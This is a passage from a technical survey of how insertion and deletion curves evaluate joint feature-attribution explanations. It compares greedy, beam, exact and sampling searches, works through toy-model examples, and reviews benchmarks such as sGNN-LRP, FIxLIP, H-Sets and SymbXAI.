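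In the A, B, C model, A contributes 4, B and C contribute 1 each, and B and C add a further 8 when both are present. The subset scores equal the model's outputs, so both kinds of search use the same numbers and any shortfall comes from the search.

### Why exact search fails

A graph with 25 nodes has 25! possible removal orders, about 1.6 × 10²⁵. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost 500 million years to check them all.

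The evaluator can avoid comparing whole orders, because the height of an insertion curve after $k$ steps depends on which $k$ features are present and not on how they got there. Write $R_S$ for the subset score of $S$. The best total of any order that begins with the features in $S$ is then

$$V(S) = R_S + \max_{i \in S} V(S \setminus \{i\}), \qquad V(\varnothing) = 0 .$$

Working from small subsets to large ones finds the exact optimum by scoring $2^{25}$ subsets, about 34 million. At 4 milliseconds per subset, one graph would take about 37 hours. An image cut into 50 regions has about 10¹⁵ subsets, so the exact method is only practical for small inputs.

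A greedy search chooses the feature that looks best at each step and never revises the choice. With 25 nodes, it compares 25 candidates, then 24, and so on, so it scores 325 subsets in total.

### Adding or removing one node at a time

Schnake and colleagues build their node-flipping orders greedily from the explanation's subset scores. For the activation task, which adds nodes to raise the output quickly, they start with an empty set $S$ and add the node

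$$v^\star = \arg\max_{v \notin S} R_{S \cup \{v\}} .$$

For the pruning task, which removes nodes while disturbing the output as little as possible, they start with the full graph $N$ and remove the node

$$v^\star = \arg\min_{v \in S} \left| R_N - R_{S \setminus \{v\}} \right| .$$

On the A, B, C model, the activation rule adds A first, because A alone gives an output of 4 while B or C alone gives 1. Adding B or C next gives 5, and adding the last feature gives 14. These outputs sum to 23, while the best order, B, C, A, reaches 25. The average over all six orders is 22.7, so greedy insertion does little better here than a random order.

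It also does worse than sorting the features by their Shapley values, a simpler explanation. These values are 4, 5 and 5 for A, B and C, and sorting by them gives 25. Because its order comes from an approximate search, a perfect joint explanation gets a lower insertion curve here than a summary that leaves out which features interact.

Schnake and colleagues warn about a bias against joint explanations. To reduce it, they replace the greedy step at regular intervals with a coarser one, which adds a node by its marginal score, a single number for that node. If the marginal scores divide the joint 8 equally between B and C, they are 4, 5 and 5, and the search starts with B. The greedy step then adds C, because {B, C} scores 10 and {A, B} scores 5, and the total is 25. For this to work, the marginal score has to include the node's share of joint terms, because B's score by itself is only 1.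 The coarser step also has to come early enough. If it comes second, after A, the total is still 23.

The pruning rule does better here. Removing A changes the output by 4, while removing B or C changes it by 9, so the rule removes A first. The order A, B, C leaves outputs of 10, 1 and 0, the best possible result for pruning. The reverse order, C, B, A, is also an optimal insertion order. Greedy removal finds the pair because removing B also removes the joint contribution of 8, whereas adding B to an empty graph does not reveal it.

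Greedy insertion can beat removal. If A's contribution rises from 4 to 8, the pruning rule still removes A first, because {B, C} scores 10 and {A, B} scores 9. The reversed removal order then totals 1 + 10 + 18 = 29, while greedy insertion totals 8 + 9 + 18 = 35, the highest possible. When subset scores take little compute, an evaluator can run both searches and keep the order with the higher predicted total, without running the model.

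### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Greedy selection has a guarantee when the score is monotone and submodular. A score is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it. It is submodular if a feature's gain never grows as the set around it grows:

$$R_{X \cup \{i\}} - R_X \;\ge\; R_{Y \cup \{i\}} - R_Y \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \text{ and } i \notin Y .$$

For such scores, the greedy set of size $k$ reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the score of the best set of that size. Redundant features fit the condition. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, adding the second after the first gains nothing.

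B and C violate this condition, because adding C to an empty set gains 1 but adding it to {B} gains 9. Greedy selection is then not guaranteed to reach any fixed percentage of the best score. If the joint contribution of B and C were 800 instead of 8, greedy selection would still start with A, and its best pair would score 5, while {B, C} would score 802.

Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues note in *Greedy PIG* (2023) that a weaker version of submodularity still guarantees a constant fraction of the best score. They consider it an open question which of these conditions real attribution problems satisfy.

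Some image methods apply greedy search to a combined score that counts what a set achieves alone and what the model loses without it:

$$F(S) = f(S) + f(N) - f(N \setminus S) .$$

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have justified this search by the submodular guarantee, and shows that $F$ is submodular only if it is additive, so the guarantee cannot otherwise apply. $F(S)$ and $F(N \setminus S)$ always add up to $2f(N)$, so if gains shrink as a set grows, they must also grow by the same amount, which is possible only if they are constant.

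The combined score is still useful. In the A, B, C model, $F$ is 8 for A, 10 each for B and C, 20 for {B, C} and 18 for {A, B}, so greedy search on $F$ gives the order B, C, A and reaches 25.

The additive case holds here, since 8 + 10 + 10 = 28, the combined score of the full set. It also holds for any model whose joint terms involve at most two features. A pair's joint term enters $F$ once when its first member joins the set and again when the other joins, so each member adds the same amount. The combined score of a single feature is then twice its Shapley value, and greedy search on $F$ is the same as sorting by Shapley values. The resulting order has the largest possible gap between the insertion and deletion areas, but it need not be best for either curve separately. For example, B, C, A is not the best deletion order.

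Terms that involve three features bring the difficulty back. Such a term enters $F$ when its first feature joins, adds nothing when the second joins, and enters again when the third joins.

### Making each subset score cheap

Greedy search needs only a few hundred subset scores, but each one can take a lot of computation. A GNN-LRP subset score sums over all walks inside the subset, and their number grows exponentially with the depth of the network. Five connected nodes in a seven-layer network have up to $5^8 = 390{,}625$ walks.

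*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to compute the same sum without listing the walks. Many walks share their upper steps, so their scores have common factors, and $ab + ac$ can be computed as $a(b + c)$. The method, sGNN-LRP, starts at the top layer, where each node in $S$ holds its share of the output. Each node in $S$ one layer below then adds up what it receives from the nodes of $S$ above it. The method repeats this down to the input and sums what arrives there. It drops anything that would pass to a node outside $S$, which removes exactly the walks that leave the subset.

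Xiong and colleagues compare the calculation to a particle that moves at random from the top layer to the bottom. The subset score corresponds to the probability that the particle stays within $S$, and standard algorithms compute such probabilities without listing every path.

Each layer requires one transfer for every pair of nodes in $S$, so the cost grows as $L|S|^2$ for $L$ layers, compared with $|S|^L$ for summing walks. With five nodes and seven layers, that is 175 transfers. The result is exact. Xiong and colleagues timed both versions on one processor for subsets of five nodes:

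| Dataset | Layers | Summing walks (ms) | Message passing (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif (synthetic graphs of 25 nodes) | 3 | 224 | 4.2 |
| BA-2motif | 5 | 6,070 | 6.4 |
| BA-2motif | 7 | 142,000 | 9.8 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 3 | 4,230 | 28.9 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 3 | 316,000 | 29.9 |
| REDDIT-BINARY (online discussions) | 5 | failed | 195 |

A failure means the computation ran out of memory or took longer than 360 seconds. At the seven-layer speeds, 325 subset scores would take about 3 seconds by message passing and almost 13 hours by summing walks. Both methods take longer on larger subsets, and the gap between them widens.

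Xiong and colleagues also changed the score itself. They argue that a subgraph is important if the model gives nearly the same prediction on it alone and a very different one on the rest of the graph. The usual subset score ignores every walk that leaves the subgraph, so it addresses only the prediction on the subgraph alone. They add the other walks at a discount:

$$R_S^{(\alpha)} = \sum_{W \text{ visits } S} \alpha^{\,\text{out}(W)} R_W ,$$

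where $\text{out}(W)$ counts the steps of walk $W$ at nodes outside $S$, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0$ only the walks inside $S$ remain, which is the original score. With $\alpha = 1$ every walk that touches $S$ counts in full, which is the presence score, the loss from removing $S$. Message passing still works, with a factor of $\alpha$ at each outside node and a correction for walks that never visit $S$.

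To see how $\alpha$ affects the search, suppose the joint 8 in the A, B, C model comes from walks with one step at B and one at C. Then {B} scores $1 + 8\alpha$ and {A, B} scores $5 + 8\alpha$, while {A} and {B, C} still score 4 and 10.

| $\alpha$ | Greedy order | Insertion sum (higher is better) | Deletion sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 23 | 11 |
| 0.5 | B, C, A | 25 | 9 |
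| 1 | B, A, C | 20 | 6 |

The middle value gives the best insertion order and the largest gives the best deletion order. The middle value improves the search because a step that adds B now gets some credit for the effect that appears once C is also added. It does not describe the model better, since it gives {B} a score of 5 although the model's output on B alone is 1.

Xiong and colleagues found that the best $\alpha$ varied with the dataset and the task, and left a procedure for choosing it to future work. An evaluator who chooses $\alpha$ by looking at the finished curves is using the model's outputs in the search, and should allow competing explanations to be tuned in the same way.

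*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, uses a related shortcut to list the most relevant walks. It replaces the sums in message passing with maxima, so that each step passes down only the strongest continuation. This finds the top walks through individual neurons exactly, but the top walks through nodes only approximately, because a node's score sums over many neurons. The list helps people see where information flows, but it does not provide an order for a deletion curve.

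### Keeping several partial orders

A beam search keeps up to $B$ partial orders, where $B$ is the beam width. At each step it extends each order by one remaining feature in every possible way, ranks the extensions by their totals so far, and keeps the best $B$. With $B = 1$, this is greedy search.

With a width of 2, beam search on the A, B, C model first keeps A, which scores 4, and B, which scores 1 and ties with C. Adding either remaining feature to A gives a total of 4 + 5 = 9, while B followed by A gives 1 + 5 = 6 and B followed by C gives 1 + 10 = 11. The search keeps the order B, C and one of the two that start with A. The final feature adds 14 to each total, giving 25 and 23, so the search returns B, C, A. On 25 nodes, a width of 2 needs at most 625 subset scores, compared with 325 for greedy search. A narrow beam can still fail. For example, if two more features each scored 4 alone,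 a width of 2 would discard both B and C at the first step.

Zhou and Shah use beam search on the model itself. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the features, so each metric has at most $L!$ possible values for a sentence with $L$ words. Their test sentences average 19 words, and $19!$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$.

Beam search requires a metric that is a sum over steps, where the term for step $k$ depends only on the $k$ highest-ranked features:

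$$m = \sum_{k=0}^{L} h(T_k) .$$

Zhou and Shah call this additivity. It is a property of the metric, unrelated to whether the explanation is additive. It lets the search compare unfinished orders by their partial sums. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and their difference are additive in this sense, but a rank correlation computed over the whole curve is not.

Beam search can be used to search for the order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On one graphics card, a beam width of 1 took 0.38 seconds per sentence and reached a difference of 0.697. A width of 100 took 4.37 seconds and reached 0.720, though widths above about 10 brought little improvement. LIME took 4.75 seconds for one explanation.

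The objective probably helps greedy search get so close. The difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency averages $f(T_k) - f(N \setminus T_k)$ over the steps. This is the combined score $F$ minus a constant, so pairs of interacting words do not cause the errors here that B and C cause in greedy insertion.

The search returns only a ranking, so the top word gets the value $L$, the next gets $L - 1$, and so on, however large the real differences between them. Zhou and Shah then shift all the values by one constant, which preserves the order, so that as many words as possible have the right sign, judged by the effect of removing each word alone.

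### Fewer runs of the model

Model-guided greedy search on an image with $n$ regions needs on the order of $n^2$ runs, because it rescores every remaining region after each choice. PhaseWin avoids most of this repetition by working in phases. Each phase scores every remaining region once and accepts the best one. It then compares the other regions' gains with that of the accepted region, adding strong candidates to a pool, dropping weak ones from the search and leaving the rest for the next phase. Within the pool, it rescores only a small window of leading candidates, and it ends the phase when their gains fall too far below that of the accepted region.

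For the CLIP ViT-L/14 image model, with images cut into 50 regions, PhaseWin used an average of 872 model runs per image and greedy search used 1,736. The area under the insertion curve was 0.799 for PhaseWin and 0.824 for greedy search.

PhaseWin's guarantee assumes that the image's regions fall into blocks, such as the parts of an object. The first region from a block must bring nearly all of that block's value, and the gains from new blocks must shrink as more blocks become active. If the number of blocks does not grow with $n$, the number of runs grows in proportion to $n$. With suitable thresholds, the score then comes close to the $1 - 1/e$ fraction, minus a small loss for differences within blocks. B and C violate the assumption however the blocks are drawn. If they share a block, the first feature brings only 1 and the second brings 9. If they are in separate blocks, the gain from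 the second block is larger when the first is active.

Greedy PIG uses gradients to avoid scoring candidates one by one. It works in rounds, using Integrated Gradients to score all features at once. After each round it selects the highest-scoring features, fixes them at their actual values, and computes new scores for the rest. Each round takes one run of Integrated Gradients, or a single gradient in a simpler version that Axiotis and colleagues, who proposed the method, found competitive.

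Repeating the calculation helps because selecting a feature changes the scores of the features it interacts with. On the A, B, C model, Integrated Gradients gives A a score of 4 and B and C scores of 5 each. Greedy PIG therefore selects B or C first. If it selects B, recomputing gives 9 for C and 4 for A, so it selects C next and reaches 25.

In the earlier model where D and E are redundant, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley values, so Greedy PIG starts with F and reaches an insertion sum of 24. Plain greedy insertion starts with D and reaches the best sum, 26. Greedy PIG therefore underrates a feature that has a substitute, whereas plain greedy insertion misses effects that appear only when features are present together.

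Axiotis and colleagues prove that a feature's Integrated Gradients score differs from the gain from adding that feature to the baseline by at most half the largest total interaction of any feature with the others, measured by second derivatives. If the features don't interact, the score equals the gain, and one round of Integrated Gradients gives the same order as greedy search.

### A separate set for each size

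An evaluator can also give up the single order, as Baniecki and colleagues do. If $M_k^{\max}$ and $M_k^{\min}$ are the sets of size $k$ with the highest and lowest subset scores, their metric, the area between the insertion and deletion curves, is

$$\mathrm{AID} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ f\big(M_k^{\max}\big) - f\big(M_k^{\min}\big) \right] .$$

The deletion curve uses the low-scoring sets as what remains after removal.

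Choosing each set separately means the sets need not be nested, but finding each one still takes a search. Once an explanation includes pair scores, finding the best set of size $k$ means choosing the $k$ tokens whose own scores and pair scores with each other have the highest sum. This hard combinatorial problem comes up twice for every size. Baniecki and colleagues use greedy subset selection and leave a method that comes closer to the optimum to future work. For large inputs they also limit the number of pairs, for example by computing interactions only among the 72 tokens with the strongest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs.

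A greedy search that only adds tokens produces nested sets, although the metric was meant to allow sets that are not nested. On the A, B, C model it would pick {A} and then {A, B} as the high sets and {B} and then {A, B} as the low sets, for an area of 3. The exact sets give an area of 8. Letting the search exchange one token at a time would fix this case, because replacing A with C turns {A, B} into {B, C}.

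### Sampling points on the curve

With pixels as features, even one curve is expensive. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a complete insertion curve takes 50,176 runs of the model. Møller and colleagues estimate the area from a random sample of $n$ points on the curve. The average height of the sampled points equals the true area on average, and the chance of a large error is limited by

$$P\left( \big| \widetilde{\mathrm{AUC}} - \mathrm{AUC} \big| > t \right) \le 2 \exp\left( \frac{-2nt^2}{(1 - f_n)(b - a)^2} \right), \qquad f_n = \frac{n-1}{d} .$$

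Here $d$ is the number of features, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest points of the curve. The bound is Serfling's inequality for sampling without replacement. Møller and colleagues print $b - a$ without the square. For a curve that stays between 0 and 1, this only makes the bound looser, but for outputs with a wider range it would overstate the accuracy.

If the curve's values lie between 0 and 1, an estimate from 200 sampled points is within 0.1 of the true area with a probability of at least 96%. The number of pixels hardly affects this.

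Møller and colleagues use the estimate to train a second network, Ra-NEM, to rank the features of any input. At each training step they draw six set sizes $k$ per image, keep the top $k$ features for each, run the model being explained, and adjust Ra-NEM so that the model's output stays close to the original. Six sizes are too few for the bound to be useful for a single image, but training averages the noise over many images.

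Choosing the top $k$ features is a yes-or-no decision, so a tiny change in a score usually changes nothing and gives no gradient to learn from. Møller and colleagues use the Gumbel top-k trick, which adds random noise to each score $a_i$ and selects the $k$ largest results. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution and is computed as $-\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to drawing $k$ features one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{a_i}$ among the features left. With scores of 4, 5 and 5 for A, B and C, A comes first in about 16% of draws and B and C in about 42% each. The noise makes training try different sets. To get a gradient, Møller and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off at rank $k$ with a smooth S-shaped one, but the model still receives an input in which each feature is either fully present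 or absent.

This moves the computation for the search into training. Afterwards, Ra-NEM needed about 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE, which runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies, needed 12.8 seconds. However, the ranking only predicts what a search would find, and Møller and colleagues note that it sometimes focuses on the wrong areas because the method no longer optimises anything for each image.

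### Sampling sets and trees

Random sampling can also look for a good set directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, start from the observation that the best set of $k$ regions need not be the beginning of a greedy ranking. Their method, TRACE, is model-guided and looks for one set of a fixed size. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw many sets of exactly $k$ regions with the Gumbel top-k trick, at first with equal chances for every region.
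2. Run the model on each set and keep the highest-scoring fraction.
3. Count how often each region appears in the sets that remain, and raise or lower its chance of selection accordingly.

After the last round, TRACE returns the best set it has found. The number of runs is the number of rounds times the number of draws per round, regardless of the number of regions. The set is not guaranteed to be optimal, and repeated searches can give different answers.

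If the evaluator needs a full order, TRACE sorts its set greedily, keeps the shortest prefix that reaches 80% of the set's score, and passes that to an ordinary greedy search. The result depends on the user's choice of $k$. With $k = 2$, the A, B, C model has only three sets to draw, so TRACE would find {B, C} and the order would reach 25. With $k = 1$, it would find {A} and the order would reach 23, as before.

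The same paper proposes CoPAIR, a deterministic method. Before the greedy search begins, it merges small regions into coarse groups, scores each group, and then scores every pair of the best groups. This detects effects that depend on two groups together and takes a few extra runs, although a coarse group can mix important regions with irrelevant ones.

A better starting set can improve one curve while worsening the other. On a ResNet-101 image classifier, starting greedy search from TRACE's set improved the insertion area from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion area from 0.130 to 0.142 (lower is better). TRACE scores a set only by what its features achieve on their own, which favours insertion.

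For graphs, *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches by pruning. The full graph is the root of a tree, and each branch removes a node to give a smaller connected subgraph. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly follows a path from the root to a leaf, choosing branches based on how often it has taken them and how good the results were. It then returns the leaf with the highest score. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the goal as finding the highest-scoring connected subgraph within a size limit, using a score adapted from Shapley values.

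SubgraphX estimates those values by running the model on altered graphs, so the search is model-guided. It outputs one subgraph rather than an order, so it gives only one point on a deletion curve. Requiring a connected subgraph keeps explanations readable and removes many candidates, but it also excludes some answers. For example, if A lies between B and C in the graph, SubgraphX can never return {B, C}.

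Simulated annealing searches over complete orders. It starts with any order, repeatedly makes a small random change such as swapping two features, and accepts the new order if it is better. It also accepts some worse orders, often at first and rarely towards the end, so that it can escape an order that no single change improves. Because it only compares complete orders, it works for metrics that are not sums over steps. Zhou and Shah suggest it for such metrics but do not test it.

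In the A, B, C model, a search may have to accept a worse order before it can reach a better one. If the search starts at A, B, C, which has a sum of 23, and may only swap neighbours, it can move to B, A, C, with a sum of 20, or to A, C, B, which also has a sum of 23. From either order with 23, it can reach 25 only through an order with 20.

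## Benchmarks that compare joint and single-feature explanations

Researchers who compare joint and single-feature explanations on deletion and insertion curves mostly find that the joint ones do better. They have tested image classifiers, models that match captions to images, sentiment classifiers and graph networks. Some researchers turn the joint scores into an ordinary heatmap before the test, while others use the joint scores to search for an order in which to delete or insert features, so the results do not all support the same conclusion.

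### Interactions folded into one heatmap

If a joint explanation ends up as one score per pixel, evaluators can sort the pixels as they would for any other method. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) compared image explanations this way. Its method, also called H-Sets, uses second derivatives of the output to find pairs of pixels whose effects depend on each other. Starting from a pixel with a high Integrated Gradients score, it merges strongly linked pairs into a set of up to 2,000 or 3,000 pixels. SAM, a segmentation model, steers each set towards pixels in the same region of the image. The method scores each set by how strongly the output reacts to its pixels along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, and the heatmap combines the scores of five sets.

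Mehrotra and colleagues tested four networks on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, averaging over 1,000 correctly classified images. They replaced the highest-scored pixels with noisy estimates and recorded how far the network's accuracy fell. The table gives the area over the resulting accuracy curve, so higher is better. Integrated Gradients scores single pixels, Archipelago scores groups of image segments, and MoXI, a method from 2024, selects groups of image patches with a simplified Shapley interaction.

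| Images | Network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB | VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB | ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
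| CUB | DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB | MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets has the highest score in every row, but scoring groups of features does not guarantee a better heatmap. On the bird photographs, Integrated Gradients beat Archipelago on all four networks and MoXI on three.

H-Sets' lead on the CUB bird images also depends on SAM and on using Integrated Gradients to choose the starting pixels. When Mehrotra and colleagues started the sets from random pixels and kept SAM, the CUB scores fell to 0.50, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.57, below Integrated Gradients on every network except MobileNetV3. When they kept the Integrated Gradients starting pixels and dropped SAM, the scores were 0.59, 0.59, 0.56 and 0.62, still below Integrated Gradients on the same three networks. The interactions seem to contribute more on ImageNet, where H-Sets with random starting pixels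 still scored 0.30 on VGG16 and 0.32 on MobileNetV3, against 0.13 and 0.06 for Integrated Gradients.

H-Sets uses object outlines from SAM, while plain Integrated Gradients does not. A useful control would average the Integrated Gradients scores within each SAM region and sort the result, to show how much of H-Sets' lead comes from the outlines alone. H-Sets is also slower, taking between 16 and 46 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the network, compared with at most a quarter of a second for Integrated Gradients.

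Because the test reduces every explanation to a heatmap, no method gains from a better search. It also leaves the set scores themselves untested.

### Captions matched to images

Baniecki and colleagues directly used the joint scores from their method, FIxLIP, to choose which tokens to show the model, with a separate set for each number of tokens. Their metric is the area between the insertion and deletion curves.

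The benchmark uses 1,000 captioned photographs from the MS COCO collection, selected as the image-caption pairs that the CLIP models rated most similar. The results therefore describe pairs that the models scored as clear matches. The benchmark rescales each curve so that the original input is at 100% and the fully masked input is at 0%. A random explanation has an area of 0 on this metric.

FIxLIP had a larger area than both Grad-ECLIP and XCLIP. Grad-ECLIP computes single-token scores from gradients, while XCLIP scores only pairs made of one word and one image patch. Baniecki and colleagues think XCLIP does badly because it has no scores for single tokens or for pairs within the image or within the caption. FIxLIP also did better on a version of CLIP that cuts the image into 196 patches instead of 49, although its faithfulness dropped as the number of tokens grew.

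In one of their examples, a photograph of a smiling man and child, FIxLIP's low-scoring set kept the caption words "man", "child" and "smiling" and masked both faces. CLIP gave this combination a lower similarity than a fully masked input. The baseline ranking left the word "restaurant" in place, and the similarity stayed near its average level. A single score cannot describe the word "child" here, as pair scores can, because the word raises the similarity when the child is visible and lowers it when the child is hidden.

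FIxLIP is fitted on random inputs that keep each token with probability $p$. As intended, it did better over the first half of the deletions with $p = 0.7$ and over the second half with $p = 0.3$.

Besides its pair scores, FIxLIP has the advantage of being fitted to the model's outputs on masked inputs, and the curves test it on inputs masked in the same way. Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million similarity scores per explanation. This is feasible because CLIP processes the image and the caption separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions give a million combinations from only 2,000 encoder runs. Grad-ECLIP works from gradients and does not use the model's outputs on masked inputs. Shapley values and Banzhaf values average a token's effect over many masked inputs, so they are better single-feature baselines for judging what the pair scores contribute.

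### Pointing at the right object

Baniecki and colleagues also tested explanations on images that each combined four ImageNet photographs, with a caption that named one, two, three or all four of the objects. They assumed that a correct explanation links each word to the patches that show its object. An explanation's score is the share of its total strength that comes from positive values between a word and its own object or negative values between a word and the other parts of the image. The averages below cover 500 inputs. A random explanation scores 0.25.

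| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single tokens) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (single tokens) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (word–patch pairs) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions (all pairs) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The difference between 0.37 and 0.86 looks large, but the format of the explanations accounts for much of it. A heatmap gives each patch one score, which has to serve for every word in the caption. With four words, a positive patch is in the right place for one word and in the wrong place for the other three. A negative patch is right for three words and wrong for one. If a share $q$ of the heatmap's total strength is negative, its score is therefore

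$$\frac{(1-q) + 3q}{4} = 0.25 + 0.5\,q .$$

A heatmap with no negative scores gets exactly 0.25, however well it reflects the model. With three words, the corresponding limit is one third, and Grad-ECLIP scored 0.33. The test shows that people need pair scores to see which word goes with which object, but it does not show that Shapley values misrepresent the model's output.

The two tests also give different results for the joint methods. XCLIP had the highest pointing score with four objects but did poorly on the insertion and deletion curves. The pointing score is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, since it rewards pointing at the object a person would choose, while CLIP may use one photograph as context for another.

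### Removing words from reviews

Schnake and colleagues (2024) tested their symbolic explanation method, SymbXAI, on BERT, a language model they used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They deleted words without filling the gaps and recorded the model's raw score for the correct sentiment, which can be negative. For SymbXAI, they chose the deletion order greedily. The baselines were a random order and orders sorted by each word's score from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or PredDiff. PredDiff scores a word by how much the output falls when only that word is removed.

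They tried to make the removal curve as low as possible by removing supporting words first, then as high as possible by removing them last. The table gives the areas for 170 sentences and for 97 longer reviews.

| Order | Sentences, lowest | Sentences, highest | Reviews, lowest | Reviews, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymbXAI | −0.39 | 6.71 | −5.42 | 6.16 |
| LRP | 0.14 | 6.49 | −4.78 | 5.47 |
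| PredDiff | 0.42 | 6.62 | −4.52 | 5.40 |
| Random | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

SymbXAI has the best result in every column, but methods that score single words achieve most of its improvement over random order. On the sentences, LRP achieves 88% of SymbXAI's improvement for the lowest curve, and PredDiff achieves 97% for the highest. On the reviews, LRP achieves 88% or 89% in each column.

The smallest lead, 6.71 against 6.62, is hard to interpret because the table gives no measure of spread. The random orders give a rough idea of the noise, because random removal has no direction and its results for the lowest and highest curves should agree. They differ by 0.26 on the sentences. That probably overstates the noise in a comparison of two good orders on the same sentences, since random orders vary more, but a lead of 0.09 on 170 sentences is still weak evidence.

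Schnake and colleagues also ran the corresponding insertion tests. For LRP and PredDiff, these gave the same eight areas as the removal tests in the table, because reversing a sorted order passes through the same inputs.

BERT is small by current standards. SPEX, a 2025 method that Baniecki and colleagues cite, extends interaction explanations to large language models. It uses a sparse Fourier transform, which recovers a function from few samples when only a few of the function's Fourier components are large.

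### Adding and pruning nodes in graphs

The 2020 paper that introduced GNN-LRP reports results for the activation and pruning tasks on seven models. On VGG-16, an image classifier that the paper treats as a graph network, GNN-LRP reached an activation area of 14.04, about 6.5% better than the 13.18 reached by a method that scores single nodes.

GNN-LRP did not always perform best; on a sentiment model, GNNExplainer had the better activation area. GNNExplainer learns a weight for each edge by looking for a masked version of the graph that preserves the prediction. This is close to what the activation task measures, so GNNExplainer's good result is unsurprising.

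Xiong and colleagues later compared their faster version, sGNN-LRP, with GNNExplainer and two kinds of node heatmap, one based on gradients and one called (Grad-)CAM. They used molecules from MUTAG, which average about 18 atoms, and sentences from Graph-SST2, which average about 10 words. They evaluated positive and negative examples separately because the areas differed greatly between them. sGNN-LRP was best in six of the eight combinations of dataset, class and task.

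That count assumes each method uses its best value of $\alpha$, the discount on walks that leave the subgraph. Xiong and colleagues chose that value from the same curves they report. This favours sGNN-LRP and GNNExplainer over the node heatmaps, which have no $\alpha$ to tune.

This benchmark comes closest to using one search for all methods. Xiong and colleagues gave GNNExplainer a subset score by adding the weights of the edges inside a subgraph, plus a discounted share of the edges that cross its boundary. GNNExplainer could then use the same greedy rules as sGNN-LRP, with edges in place of walks. Because GNNExplainer's edge scores are a simple kind of joint attribution, the comparison shows the value of longer walks more than that of joint scores in general.

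Xiong and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic graphs of 25 nodes, five of which form one of two planted patterns. The pattern determines the class, and the networks classified nearly all the test graphs correctly. The measure was how often the first five nodes in the activation order were exactly the planted five. Xiong and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ close to 0, which they expected because the other 20 nodes are random and carry no information about the class.

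A planted pattern is an imperfect ground truth for explanations, because a network may need only some of the pattern's five nodes to tell two patterns apart. An explanation that left out the other nodes would be faithful to the network but would still count as wrong. This experiment also varied $\alpha$ within one method, so it does not compare joint scores with single-feature scores.

### What the search contributes

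The caption and review benchmarks ordered features with a search for the joint explanations and with a sort for the single-feature explanations. A better curve could come from more accurate information about the model or from a better ordering method, and the results don't separate the two.

Running the same greedy search on every explanation would not separate them. For an additive explanation, a greedy search returns the sorted order, so in the review benchmark it would have given LRP and PredDiff the same order as sorting did.

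Schnake and colleagues attribute their lead to queries that describe which words are present and which are absent at each step, which single-word scores cannot do. This is a large part of the case for letting each method use all its information. On this view, the curve tests how well an explanation predicts the model's output on subsets of the input, and turning a joint explanation into a heatmap before the test would discard its more detailed predictions.

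The argument is sound for an explanation computed once, on the full input. It is weaker support for the claim that joint scores are necessary, because an evaluator could also rerun a single-feature method after each removal. In the A, B, C model, sorting by PredDiff scores gives the order B, C, A, which is not the best deletion order. If the evaluator removes B and then recomputes the scores, A is removed next, which gives the best order, B, A, C, without a score for any pair.

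Greedy PIG takes this approach, recomputing Integrated Gradients after each round of selection. The caption and review benchmarks have no such baseline. If LRP, recomputed after each deleted word, matched SymbXAI's curves, SymbXAI's lead in the review table would come from updating the scores, and the joint terms would be one of several ways to update them.

SymbXAI's results give a rough idea of how much the choice of search matters. Finding the highest removal curve and finding the highest insertion curve are the same problem, searched from opposite ends, and the same is true of the lowest curves. Both searches use the same explanation, so any difference between their areas comes from the greedy search. On the reviews, the highest areas were 6.16 for removal and 6.04 for insertion, and the lowest were −5.42 and −5.56. These differences of 0.12 and 0.14 are smaller than SymbXAI's lead over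 LRP on these tasks, which was between 0.57 and 0.78. On the sentences, the direction of the search changed the areas by at most 0.03.

These differences are small compared with the lead on the reviews, so a lucky choice of direction is unlikely to explain that lead. They do not show how much SymbXAI gains from updating its choices at every step, because it does so in both directions.

### When the explanation's score is the model's output

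A more serious problem arises if the explanation contains the outputs that the test measures. Schnake and colleagues compute the multi-order terms in two ways. Propagation-based terms come from walk scores on the full input, as in GNN-LRP. Perturbation-based terms are Harsanyi dividends, which require running the model on reduced inputs. If the terms are perturbation-based and every weight is 1, the score for the absence of a set of features is the model's output with those features removed.

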